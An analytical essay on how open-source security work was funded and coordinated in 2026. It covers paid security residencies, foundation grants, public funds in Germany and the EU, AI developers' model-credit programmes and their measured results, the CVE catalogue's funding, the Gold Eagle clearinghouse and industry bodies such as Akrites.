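Alpha-Omega's main approach is to pay security specialists itself. By June 2026 it was funding 30 security engineers in residence across Rust, PHP, Ruby, FreeBSD and other open-source communities, according to *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation* (Swillus, 2026). They work alongside existing maintainers and help with triage and repairs.

The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes one of these posts. Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on Rust's package manager since 2018, reviews important code and triages reports before they reach a maintainer. Part of the $12.5 million funds him to do this full-time, initially for only six months. Hiring someone the community already knows avoids much of the trust problem that XZ exposed.

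The organisers of Drupal, a system for building websites, chose to spend the grant on several part-time roles rather than one full-time engineer. Drupal doesn't let engineers approve their own fixes, so a single hire would probably have produced work faster than the volunteers could review it. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the part-time roles include one person to write fixes, two to review them and one to protect the project's own infrastructure. Both reviewers were already on Drupal's volunteer security team, so the grant also pays for some work they used to do for free.

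The team resolved ten security issues in its first six weeks. It had promised at least eight over six months, which suggests both that the target was low and that the team was quick. Members had expected to spend most of their effort finding and fixing flaws, but Farriss, who helps coordinate the initiative, found that the harder task was adapting Drupal's process to a stream of unexpectedly good AI-assisted reports. By the end of October, Alpha-Omega was crediting the initiative with handling 256 security advisories in five months.

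OSTIF has a team of six full-time researchers for projects that get little other support, which gives some help to volunteers without a foundation's support. The team had a backlog of about 450 reported issues, or about 75 per researcher, when Woeste described its work. The researchers check every report themselves and review any proposed fix before approaching the maintainers.

If these specialists are judged by the number of flaws they find, they have a reason to report trivial ones. The Eclipse Foundation, which used its grant to fill two posts, intends to judge them by trust, accuracy and practical reduction of risk, not by vulnerability counts for their own sake. This is sensible, but it gives outsiders less to check.

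### Gifts to foundations

Anthropic has also given money directly to two foundations. In January 2026 it agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly to secure the Python language and its package registry. The money also supports the foundation's general work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, found the gift especially welcome because the foundation had withdrawn an application to the US National Science Foundation in October 2025.

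The Apache Software Foundation received another $1.5 million in April, which it said would help pay for build systems, security processes, project services and community support. FOSS Force's *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?* notes that most donations to Apache go into a general fund for its 350 or so projects. Splitting the $1.5 million evenly would give each project about $4,300, so spending on shared services makes sense. But Apache had the same arrangement when the Log4j flaw appeared, and it still leaves most volunteers unpaid.

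A day after announcing the donation, Apache launched a $10 million "responsible AI" initiative with $1.75 million in hand. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) reports that this sum combined Anthropic's $1.5 million gift with money from Alpha-Omega, which would make Alpha-Omega's share $250,000. Apache described the initiative as support for the open-source infrastructure that AI depends on, so its purpose overlaps with that of the donation, but a donor would need a more detailed account to know how much went on security.

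### Germany's public fund

Germany pays for similar work out of taxes. Its Sovereign Tech Fund began investing in 2022 and became part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. By then it had put more than €23.5 million into over 60 technologies, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. That averages about €390,000 per technology, enough to pay one person for several years.

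heise's *More than funding* reports that the fund had received 500 applications for €114 million, nearly five times what it had made available. The government planned to raise the funding to €29 million in the next federal budget.

The fund contracts with developers for agreed pieces of work. When choosing among applications, its staff consider how widely other software relies on a component and how vulnerable that component is. A project can therefore qualify even if no cloud company needs it. But someone has to write the application, which is hardest for maintainers with the least time.

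The agency's other programmes include a fellowship for maintainers and a resilience programme for dealing with bugs. The fellowship comes closest to paying for someone's continuing work rather than a project with an end date.

Its spending is easier to measure than its effect, because much of the benefit of good maintenance is preventing failures, and nobody can observe the failures it prevented. A count of funded technologies shows that the money reached many projects, but not whether they were the right ones or would have found funding elsewhere.

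### Proposals for a European fund

Several groups want the European Union to do the same on a larger scale. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology, produced a study with researchers at Fraunhofer ISI and the European University Institute. GitHub helped pay for it and staff at the German agency gave feedback, so some of the people involved had an interest in the result.

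Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes the study's two designs. The "moonshot" design is a central EU institution. Under the "pragmatic" design, a group of member states would provide the initial money and then apply for more from the EU budget. The pragmatic design would probably be quicker to start because it needs only the willing governments, but other member states could benefit without contributing.

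The campaign continued in May 2026 with OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026), an open letter to the president of the European Commission and two of her colleagues. The OSI, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, had also asked the Commission for a European Sovereign Tech Fund and continued funding for the existing Next Generation Internet programme.

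An annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) refers to a planned "Open Source Maintenance Instrument". One indicator is the share of software on an EU list of critical dependencies that receives active support from the instrument. The instrument could use such a list to reach projects whose maintainers never apply for support. But the indicator would count a library as supported whether it received a full-time engineer or a very small grant.

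*Europe turns to Open Source for independence* reports that the strategy comes with €2 billion over seven years for open source. That is about €286 million a year, far more than Alpha-Omega or the German fund has had. Maintenance will get only part of it, because the strategy also covers public procurement, technical standards and new open-source products. The strategy is a policy document without the force of law, so the money for maintainers depends on later decisions.

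### One-off grants and lasting posts

One-off payments suit work that has a clear end, such as a security audit. Hex, the package registry for the Erlang and Elixir programming languages, has served 15 billion downloads but had never had a comprehensive outside audit until Alpha-Omega paid for one. The first thorough review of old code is likely to find the serious flaws that are easiest to spot, so a small grant can achieve a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, OSTIF published reviews of four Python libraries with Alpha-Omega's support (Woeste, 2026).

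But code keeps changing after the auditors leave, and new reports keep arriving. Someone has to deal with them, preferably someone who remembers how the project handled similar reports and why. Repeated short grants can pay for this, but the project may lose that person in any gap between grants. Many of the posts that Alpha-Omega funds are similarly short-term. Rust's was initially for six months, and Drupal's grant consists of two three-month phases.

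A temporary specialist can leave behind useful tools and documentation. The Drupal team is building tools to spot duplicate reports and search about 40,000 old security emails, and Rust plans to document its methods and share them with other projects. This work should make future reports quicker to handle, but someone will have to maintain the tools. After six weeks, Farriss concluded that security work and release management need a "durable, community-owned funding model".

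Employing specialists permanently would cost more than the present grants, but not an enormous amount. At an assumed $150,000 each, 30 specialists would cost $4.5 million a year, so the $12.5 million fund could employ them for less than three years if it paid for nothing else. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need about $113 million to employ them indefinitely. Alternatively, the companies or a government could commit $4.5 million every year, but the posts would last only as long as the commitment did.

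## Free and discounted AI models for defenders

AI developers have offered defenders far more in free or discounted use of their models than in cash. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In August 2026 it added $35 million in credits for open-source security. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for water utilities, local governments and other defenders with small budgets. Economists call this kind of support an in-kind subsidy, because recipients get a particular product instead of money they can spend as they choose.

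### What a credit costs and what it is worth

A $1 credit buys $1 of model use at the developer's list price. Suppose the computing costs the developer 40 cents. A gift of $100,000 in credits then costs the developer $40,000, as long as it has spare computing capacity. If it doesn't, the free use displaces paying customers and the cost is closer to $100,000.

Free model credits may be worth much less to the recipient than their face value. An open-source project might have a use for $10,000 worth of scans but mostly need someone to review patches. If it received $100,000 in cash, it would spend $10,000 on scans and $90,000 on a reviewer. The same amount in credits would leave it with $90,000 worth of extra scans that nobody has time to read. If those credits cost the AI developer at least $40,000 to provide, it could give $40,000 in cash instead at no extra cost. The project could then buy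 the scans and have $30,000 left for a reviewer.

Credits can be better than cash when the model isn't on general sale. In April 2026, an ordinary company could not buy access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing.

Credits also run out. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview, a team that sends the model 200 million tokens a month and receives 20 million would then pay $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. OpenAI wants recipients to use up its $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. The deadline gets help to defenders quickly, but it also gives a utility with a month left a reason to run another scan even if it hasn't repaired the flaws from the last one.

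The recipient usually supplies the labour needed to choose what to scan, check the results, test each fix and install it without breaking anything. Some programmes include engineers or training, which cost more than model access alone and are harder to extend to thousands of organisations.

### Deciding who gets access

A model that can find a flaw can often help exploit it, so developers vet applicants. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three access tiers, which give security professionals advanced capabilities with fewer automatic blocks on their work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

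Vetting makes it harder for attackers to get access to the models, but it also favours organisations that are already well run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that new members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. A town that needs help because it has no security staff might fail such a check for that same reason.

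Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving users a model's results without direct access to it. In August Anthropic said it was building Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into its partners' security products. A customer of such a product might receive suggested patches but be unable to ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, works similarly, and a person has to approve every patch. This wider access isn't necessarily subsidised, though. Anthropic charges customers their usual rates for Claude Security scans with Mythos 5.

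### Anthropic's programmes

Glasswing started with about 50 organisations and added roughly 150 in June, including technology firms and suppliers of essential services to hospitals and energy companies. An even split of the $100 million would have come to $2 million for each of the first 50 or $500,000 for each of the 200. The real split was probably very uneven, because a large software company has far more code to scan than a small foundation.

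Anthropic said the programme had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws by the time of the June expansion. It also said that finding flaws was becoming less of a bottleneck than verifying, disclosing and patching them and deploying the fixes. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic planned to give priority in the next round to infrastructure providers, safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software.

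The $35 million in credits announced in August belongs to the Defender Advantage Fund. The fund gives grants to organisations that help open-source maintainers patch live flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, and make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic chose to start with a few large pilot grants. The Next Web (2026) argued that the fund was aimed at "the real bottleneck", since patching had fallen behind discovery. That is right about the fund's purpose, but the fund provides credits, so others still have to do the reviewing.

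Preventing whole classes of attack may be the best use of the credits. Many of the publicly recorded flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. Rewriting a component in a language that prevents such errors could remove hundreds of flaws without anyone finding and reporting each one. But rewriting takes a lot of work, and the new code can contain other mistakes.

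In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects and emails the results to their maintainers. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if the model has one. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports before they go out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that Anthropic had found human checking was delaying its research.

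The service resembles Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has tested open-source code since 2016 by feeding it random data. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that maintainers had submitted 116 requests to the scanner's public repository around the time of the launch. It also reports that the Defender Advantage Fund keeps the scans free. If so, part of a fund that Anthropic presented mainly as help with fixing vulnerabilities is paying to find more of them.

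Anthropic's Cyber Mission consists of OSS Scanner and the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which is for power grids, water systems and transport. The program concentrates on operational technology, meaning the controllers, software and networks that run physical plants. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, points out that operators often can't switch this equipment off to patch it, so a known flaw may go unfixed for years.

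The programme has eleven founding partners, including the consultancy Deloitte, the security firm Dragos and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic will provide models, on-site engineers and threat research. Working through these companies makes sense because utilities already depend on them, and an equipment maker can write one fix for all its customers, though each plant still has to install it. Axios, which Constantin cites, found it unclear how the partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities, and Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing.

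Anthropic also started a programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had offered models and technical support to more than half the states. Constantin describes the same help as already given. The difference matters because an offer doesn't make a state safer if it has no staff to act on it.

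### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's cybersecurity grants support the development of new defensive tools. OpenAI suggested projects such as collecting data from defenders to train defensive AI agents, detecting attempts to trick people into giving attackers access, and automating the triage of security incidents. A successful tool could help many organisations, though each would still need someone to run it.

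Models often refuse security work because it looks like an attack. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes those limits for defenders the company has vetted. This permission is separate from help with the cost of using a model, and a small organisation may need both.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a $1 billion commitment that gives priority to American water and electricity providers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, with partner countries to follow. It describes the $1 billion both as subsidised access and as a package that includes training, technical support and partnerships. It doesn't explain how much of the total each part accounts for or how discounts are counted. If a utility pays $20,000 for $100,000 worth of use, OpenAI could reasonably record a contribution of $80,000, but a headline figure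 based on total use would be $100,000.

To spend $1 billion in six months, OpenAI would have to spend about $167 million a month. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak when OpenAI announced the commitment on 3 September, and an even split would give each $500,000. But these users include cybersecurity companies and defence organisations, and the small utilities the money is supposed to reach will probably take longer to sign up and find uses for it. If OpenAI cares most about meeting its deadline, it will be tempted to favour organisations that can use a lot of computing quickly.

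The Daybreak announcement has more about participation than about repairs. Partners had built the models into more than 35 products and services, and OpenAI had held a second meeting for utilities, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. The closest thing to a result came after attacks on US water systems, when OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. Teams used it to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the patches worked while water service continued. This example shows that the help can work, but OpenAI didn't give the number of utilities or fixes, so we don't know how often it does.

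The most promising part for small organisations may be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat intelligence with thousands of public bodies and has lost its federal funding. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help checking findings and organising repairs. Many of MS-ISAC's members already know and trust it, so it can bring in organisations that would never apply to an AI company. However, the pilot will need people as well as credits to reach the rest of the membership.

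OpenAI takes a similar approach to biological threats with Rosalind Biodefense. A model might shorten the search for a vaccine or diagnostic, but credits don't pay for the laboratory testing and manufacturing that are still needed.

Google has provided free security testing through OSS-Fuzz for much longer than either company. In the Linux Foundation's March announcement, Four Flynn of Google DeepMind also mentioned Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes fixes for them. Covering both stages is sensible because a report with a good patch takes less of a maintainer's time. Flynn said the aim was to give maintainers these capabilities, but gave no figures for what the tools had achieved.

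### The slowest stage sets the number of fixes

A flaw stops being a danger only after someone has found it, confirmed it, patched it and installed the patch. In a steady flow of work, the number of fixes delivered each month can't exceed the capacity of the slowest stage:

fixes delivered = min(found, confirmed, patched, installed)

Here "installed" means the number of flaws for which most users have put the patch in place. The table gives an invented example.

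| Monthly capacity | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed | Fixes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,000 | 600 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding doubled | 8,000 | 600 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Installing doubled | 4,000 | 600 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Patching and installing doubled | 4,000 | 600 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling the number of flaws found does not increase the number of fixes installed. Doubling installation capacity adds 50 fixes a month instead of 100, because patching then becomes the slowest stage. A funder therefore has to keep checking which stage is slowest.

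The formula assumes that each stage has its own workers. In a small open-source project, the same person often checks reports and writes patches, so extra reports can reduce the number of flaws fixed. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month, and needs two hours to check a report and six to fix a real flaw. If five genuine reports arrive, the maintainer has just enough time to check and fix them all. If 15 arrive, checking them all takes 30 hours, and the remaining ten are enough for one fix and part of another.

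However, finding more flaws can help even when the number of fixes stays the same. A project that can repair only 100 flaws is better off choosing the worst 100 from 8,000 than from 4,000, provided the severity ratings are reliable enough to choose by. Anthropic acknowledges that OSS Scanner can overstate severity or misidentify what a project considers a security problem.

### Candidates, confirmed flaws and fixes

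In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity writes that Anthropic's Glasswing ledger opened in May with 23,019 findings. These were suspected flaws, most of which no person had checked.

From then until 2 November, Anthropic counted an average of about 2,700 new candidates, 640 reports to maintainers and 97 patches a month. Some of the gap between reports and patches is due to delay, since maintainers had had little time to deal with October's reports. But at 97 patches a month, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still unpatched, assuming that all of them deserved a patch and no more arrived. Installing the patches could be slower still, but Anthropic doesn't measure that.

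Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, and Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. But if maintainers are already falling behind, faster reporting mostly means that bugs wait for maintainers instead of for Anthropic. OSS Scanner can increase the number of fixes only in projects whose maintainers have time for more reports.

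Garrity's assessment is harsher: he counts 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, including which ones attackers are using, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge those flaws. But its numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and anyone can check them. How bad the share of fixed findings looks depends heavily on which total the 217 is divided by.

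| Compared with | 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 629 patched on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | 0.57% | 1.7% |
| 6,009 flaws confirmed by outside firms | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 5,087 findings reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they can't be expected to fix flaws nobody has told them about. The middle row is only approximate, because some patches were for flaws the firms never reviewed. The first row shows how few of the models' candidates have led to a fix so far, but some of them will turn out not to be flaws.

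The ledger also seems to understate the number of fixes. Garrity traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic, more than twice the 217. A CVE doesn't prove that a fix exists, but maintainers often publish the two together, and some release fixes without any public notice. The figure of 629 could be too high. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched if a patch "has landed after the report was sent", which may include fixes prompted by somebody else's report.

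Another of Garrity's criticisms rests on a misreading of the term "duplicate" in the ledger. It means a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, whereas findings that repeat an issue somebody else already knew about are listed as "withdrawn". Between 8 September and 2 November, duplicates rose from two to 1,670, while fixes rose by only 15. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people were finding and repairing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting, but withdrawn findings rose by only 174.

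Anthropic says it had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers before it removed them from its totals in November. In early October, Infobae put the number of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers at about 5,000. The figure on the November dashboard is 3,225. The drop is close to the number of new duplicates, so maintainers may have received well over a thousand reports of flaws that Anthropic had already told them about.

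Garrity also objects that the share of reviewed findings the outside firms confirmed as real rose to 94.2% while duplicates piled up. Both can be true, because that share includes duplicates of real flaws.

Most of Glasswing's work may not appear in these records. Anthropic reports that its partners have verified 129,000 flaws, mainly in code that outsiders can't inspect. If the partners had fixed 1% of them, that would be about 1,300 fixes, twice as many as on the public dashboard. Companies can assign paid staff to repair their own products, so a much higher share is plausible. But the 129,000 figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, and nobody outside the programme can tell how serious they were or how many customers have installed the fixes.

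Customers may well be the next bottleneck, because they have more updates to install as Glasswing's partners fix more flaws in their own products. In June, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned that companies should expect vendor advisories to arrive faster than their maintenance schedules could handle, according to Help Net Security.

### Who checks the reports

Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225, or 63%, directly to maintainers without the usual outside check. Garrity argues that OSS Scanner shifts the work of validation onto maintainers. His main example is cURL, the project that had ended its bug bounty in January. cURL published 34 reports from the scanner. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. At two hours each, checking the 25 decided reports would have taken 50 hours.

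Anthropic's own test went much better. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong.

Both results could be accurate. The testers looked at 48 projects, while cURL is one project whose code people have examined unusually closely. Testers also judge bugs differently from maintainers. A tester asks whether a bug is real and exploitable, but a maintainer may reject a real bug because it could cause harm only if a user did something the project already warns against. The maintainer's verdict is more useful for estimating how much time the scanner will take up.

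Some maintainers do want the raw reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation found that Anthropic's reports, even without human review, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He told Help Net Security that a working exploit makes the biggest difference because an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately. Johnson also reports that Anthropic created the service after some projects asked for everything the model had found.

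Maintainers have to opt in, and can pause the reports or leave. They can set what the scanner tests and how it rates severity. The usual 90-day deadline before publication applies only if Anthropic later validates the finding. These terms address most of the complaint about unwanted work, at least for projects that understand what they are agreeing to.

They also limit whom the service can help. Anthropic intends it for established projects that already keep up with serious, verified reports and have time for more. The bottleneck arithmetic supports this choice, because these projects can use extra findings. An exhausted volunteer gets nothing from the service and still needs somebody to check reports and write patches. In the long term, Anthropic aims to automate most of that work too. If it succeeds, credits could eventually replace some of the labour they now create.

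### Marketing and dependence

Garrity wondered early on whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign", because Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but offered little evidence. The company has since published much more evidence, including figures that don't help its case. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", which it would probably have left out if Glasswing were purely a publicity exercise.

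The programmes can still be good business for the companies that offer them. Credits let a security team try an expensive product and build its routine around it before it has to pay. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* also notes that Google and Anthropic rely heavily on open-source code, so they have the same selfish reason as other users to protect the parts they depend on.

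Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he traced to Anthropic. He treats this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than the company implied. It could equally mean that defenders fixed them in time, which was the programme's aim. Choosing between these explanations would require a comparable set of flaws that nobody fixed early.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a more lasting concern. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Glasswing's expansion was a good move. But in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she questions whether AI companies should run security partnerships, set the terms and choose whom to invite. A government agency that did this would have to answer to voters. Ji also sees a "huge, open question" over how much organisations with few resources will benefit.

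The terms can be one-sided. Constantin reports that Anthropic caps its liability for OSS Scanner at $1,000, so if a maintainer accepts a bad patch that causes damage, the project and its users bear almost all the cost. A higher cap might make it impossible to offer the service for free.

Competition should reduce the dependence somewhat. OpenAI and Google have their own programmes, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Defenders would then have more suppliers to choose from, although attackers would too. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could choose recipients by need and buy from whichever developer offered the best price, but it would need its own cash budget.

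## Who is responsible for fixing shared software

Between May and July 2026, the US government and several groups of companies set up at least six bodies to coordinate repairs to open-source software. None of them owns the code it wants to fix. To see where they could help, suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a compression library. One volunteer maintains the library, 300 companies build it into their products, and a hospital uses one of those products to back up its files.

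| Step | Who has a duty | Who has the means | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Nobody | Researchers, AI developers and attackers | The finder |
| Listing it publicly | Organisations that have agreed to assign numbers | The same organisations | The US government and those organisations |
| Writing the patch | Nobody | The volunteer, or a company that knows the code | The volunteer, in unpaid hours |
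| Putting the patch into products | Vendors, under some contracts and a new EU law | Vendors | Vendors, and their customers through prices |
| Installing it | The hospital, under data-protection and safety rules | The hospital's IT staff, if it has any | The hospital |

Nobody has a duty to write the patch, yet both later steps depend on it. The hospital can't install an update that its vendor hasn't released, and the vendor will often wait for the volunteer's patch. Any of the 300 vendors could write the patch instead, but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

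### One catalogue and one contract

People can't coordinate a repair unless they know they are talking about the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. Security scanners, patching tools and official warnings rely on these numbers. More than 460 organisations around the world assign them, but MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

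In April 2025 MITRE warned that this contract was about to expire. If it had expired, existing entries would have stayed online but MITRE would have stopped adding new ones, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026.

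CISA later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration, but MITRE had thanked the government for finding "incremental funding". Both accounts could be true if CISA had the money but was slow to commit it. Either way, a contract delay at one agency nearly interrupted a service that defenders use worldwide.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and that the programme has apparently moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, who sits on the programme's board, said it used to compete for whatever was left over. His account is hard to check because the contract is secret. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2026), a member asked again in January to see it, but the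 secretariat could not provide it. The minutes also state that there would be no funding cliff in March.

A budget line is still easier to remove than a law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan in June to write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill. Board members had been wary of an earlier draft from a congressional committee because, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted the people who run the programme. The board members also feared that detailed legislation would make the programme less flexible.

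Industry could pay instead, but CISA (2025) argued against privatising the programme. Software companies sometimes prefer to keep flaws quiet, and they might gain influence over a catalogue that depended on their contributions. CISA was defending its own role, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. CISA also said it was looking at more varied sources of funding.

Funding from several governments would make the CVE programme less dependent on Washington without giving vendors more control. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became the programme's central contact for European public bodies in November 2025, and it has also launched its own system of identifiers. A second system would be useful if CVE lapsed again. But if the two systems diverge, defenders will have to work out which identifiers refer to the same flaw, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve.

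The money that keeps the CVE catalogue running doesn't pay for assessing the flaws it lists. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, or about 263 a day. A separate US government database, the NVD, adds severity scores. IT Pro's *The CVE system isn’t working* cites research by the security company Sonatype that found 64% of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025 had no NVD score. The average delay was more than six weeks. A hospital that can install only a few updates a month needs those scores much sooner.

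### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response to the flood of AI-generated reports is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of War. The White House (2026) announced its launch in July and said the clearinghouse would use "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with little or no new money. Participation is voluntary. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* noted that the government had not named the companies involved.

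ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that Gold Eagle does the early part of triage by screening reports, removing duplicates and opening a case for each suitable report in VINCE, a platform for coordinating the disclosure of flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has done this kind of work for decades. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the checked findings are intended for software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. On paper, then, priority goes to those who can repair a flaw or would suffer most from it.

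The main weakness is a shortage of analysts. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center "is not currently funded with enough analysts" for a programme of this size. If each report took two hours to check, 2,000 reports a month would need about 25 full-time analysts. Automation should lower that number, but the hardest cases will still need people. Moussouris also warned that keeping details of unpatched flaws in one place creates an attractive target for hackers.

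Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse. He would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost many of its staff. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government could usefully tell operators about a flaw and what to do about it. Both men work for security companies, so they may be inclined to favour private solutions. But Lorenc's point is persuasive, because the government knows which hospitals and power companies are at risk and a volunteer maintainer doesn't.

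After a warning, the operator still has to install the fix. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports criticism that coordination doesn't supply the engineers to install fixes or the maintenance windows to do it safely. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate before sharing security information. When the clearinghouse opened, the main legal protections for companies that share it ran only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

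### The industry's own bodies

The broadest private effort is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cisco, Citi, JPMorganChase and the Rust Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega, a fund that big technology companies pay into, is providing the initial funding, and members contribute money and engineers.

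Some of the contributions may be in kind. *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes the developer Eli Schwartz, who had heard that members could pay their dues in AI credits. This is hearsay, but it would matter if true, because Akrites needs people to check reports and AI credits would not pay for them.

Akrites (2026) confirmed on a security mailing list that it takes in reports, removes duplicates and checks the rest, produces fixes, and then coordinates disclosure. It returns fixes to the original project on the maintainer's terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort". Akrites comes closer than any other body to taking responsibility for writing the patch. However, its promise is voluntary and covers only the latest version of the software. Many organisations run older versions because an upgrade might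 break something else.

Those older versions are a business opportunity for IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which launched Lightwell in May. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it serves the company's enterprise customers where the versions they use are at risk. Lightwell has $5 billion in backing, 400 times the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies pooled for open-source security in March. The sums aren't equivalent, though, because a company that invests in a service for its customers expects to earn some of the money back.

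Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, launched Athena in mid-June. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find flaws "they are not equipped to fix". Banks have the money and a strong reason to act, but few of their employees know the code, so this problem is different from free-riding. In June, a Linux Foundation forum for financial companies also set up a body for the industry, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA).

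Many companies belong to more than one of these bodies. SecurityWeek found that many Athena members also support Akrites. This overlap should make it easier to share findings, but it also means that the same large banks and technology companies are setting priorities in several bodies. A library that matters mainly to schools or small clinics could be left off every priority list. Until the bodies agree on who handles what, a maintainer might hear about the same flaw from several of them. Lorenc expects to end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

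### Who gets the fix first

Attackers can compare a published patch with the old code to find the flaw, then look for machines that haven't installed the update. Building an attack this way used to take skill and time, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI can now do it within minutes. Some defenders therefore want important operators to receive fixes before the public does. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, said at the launch of Akrites that the effort should measure success "in patch deployment, not patch publication".

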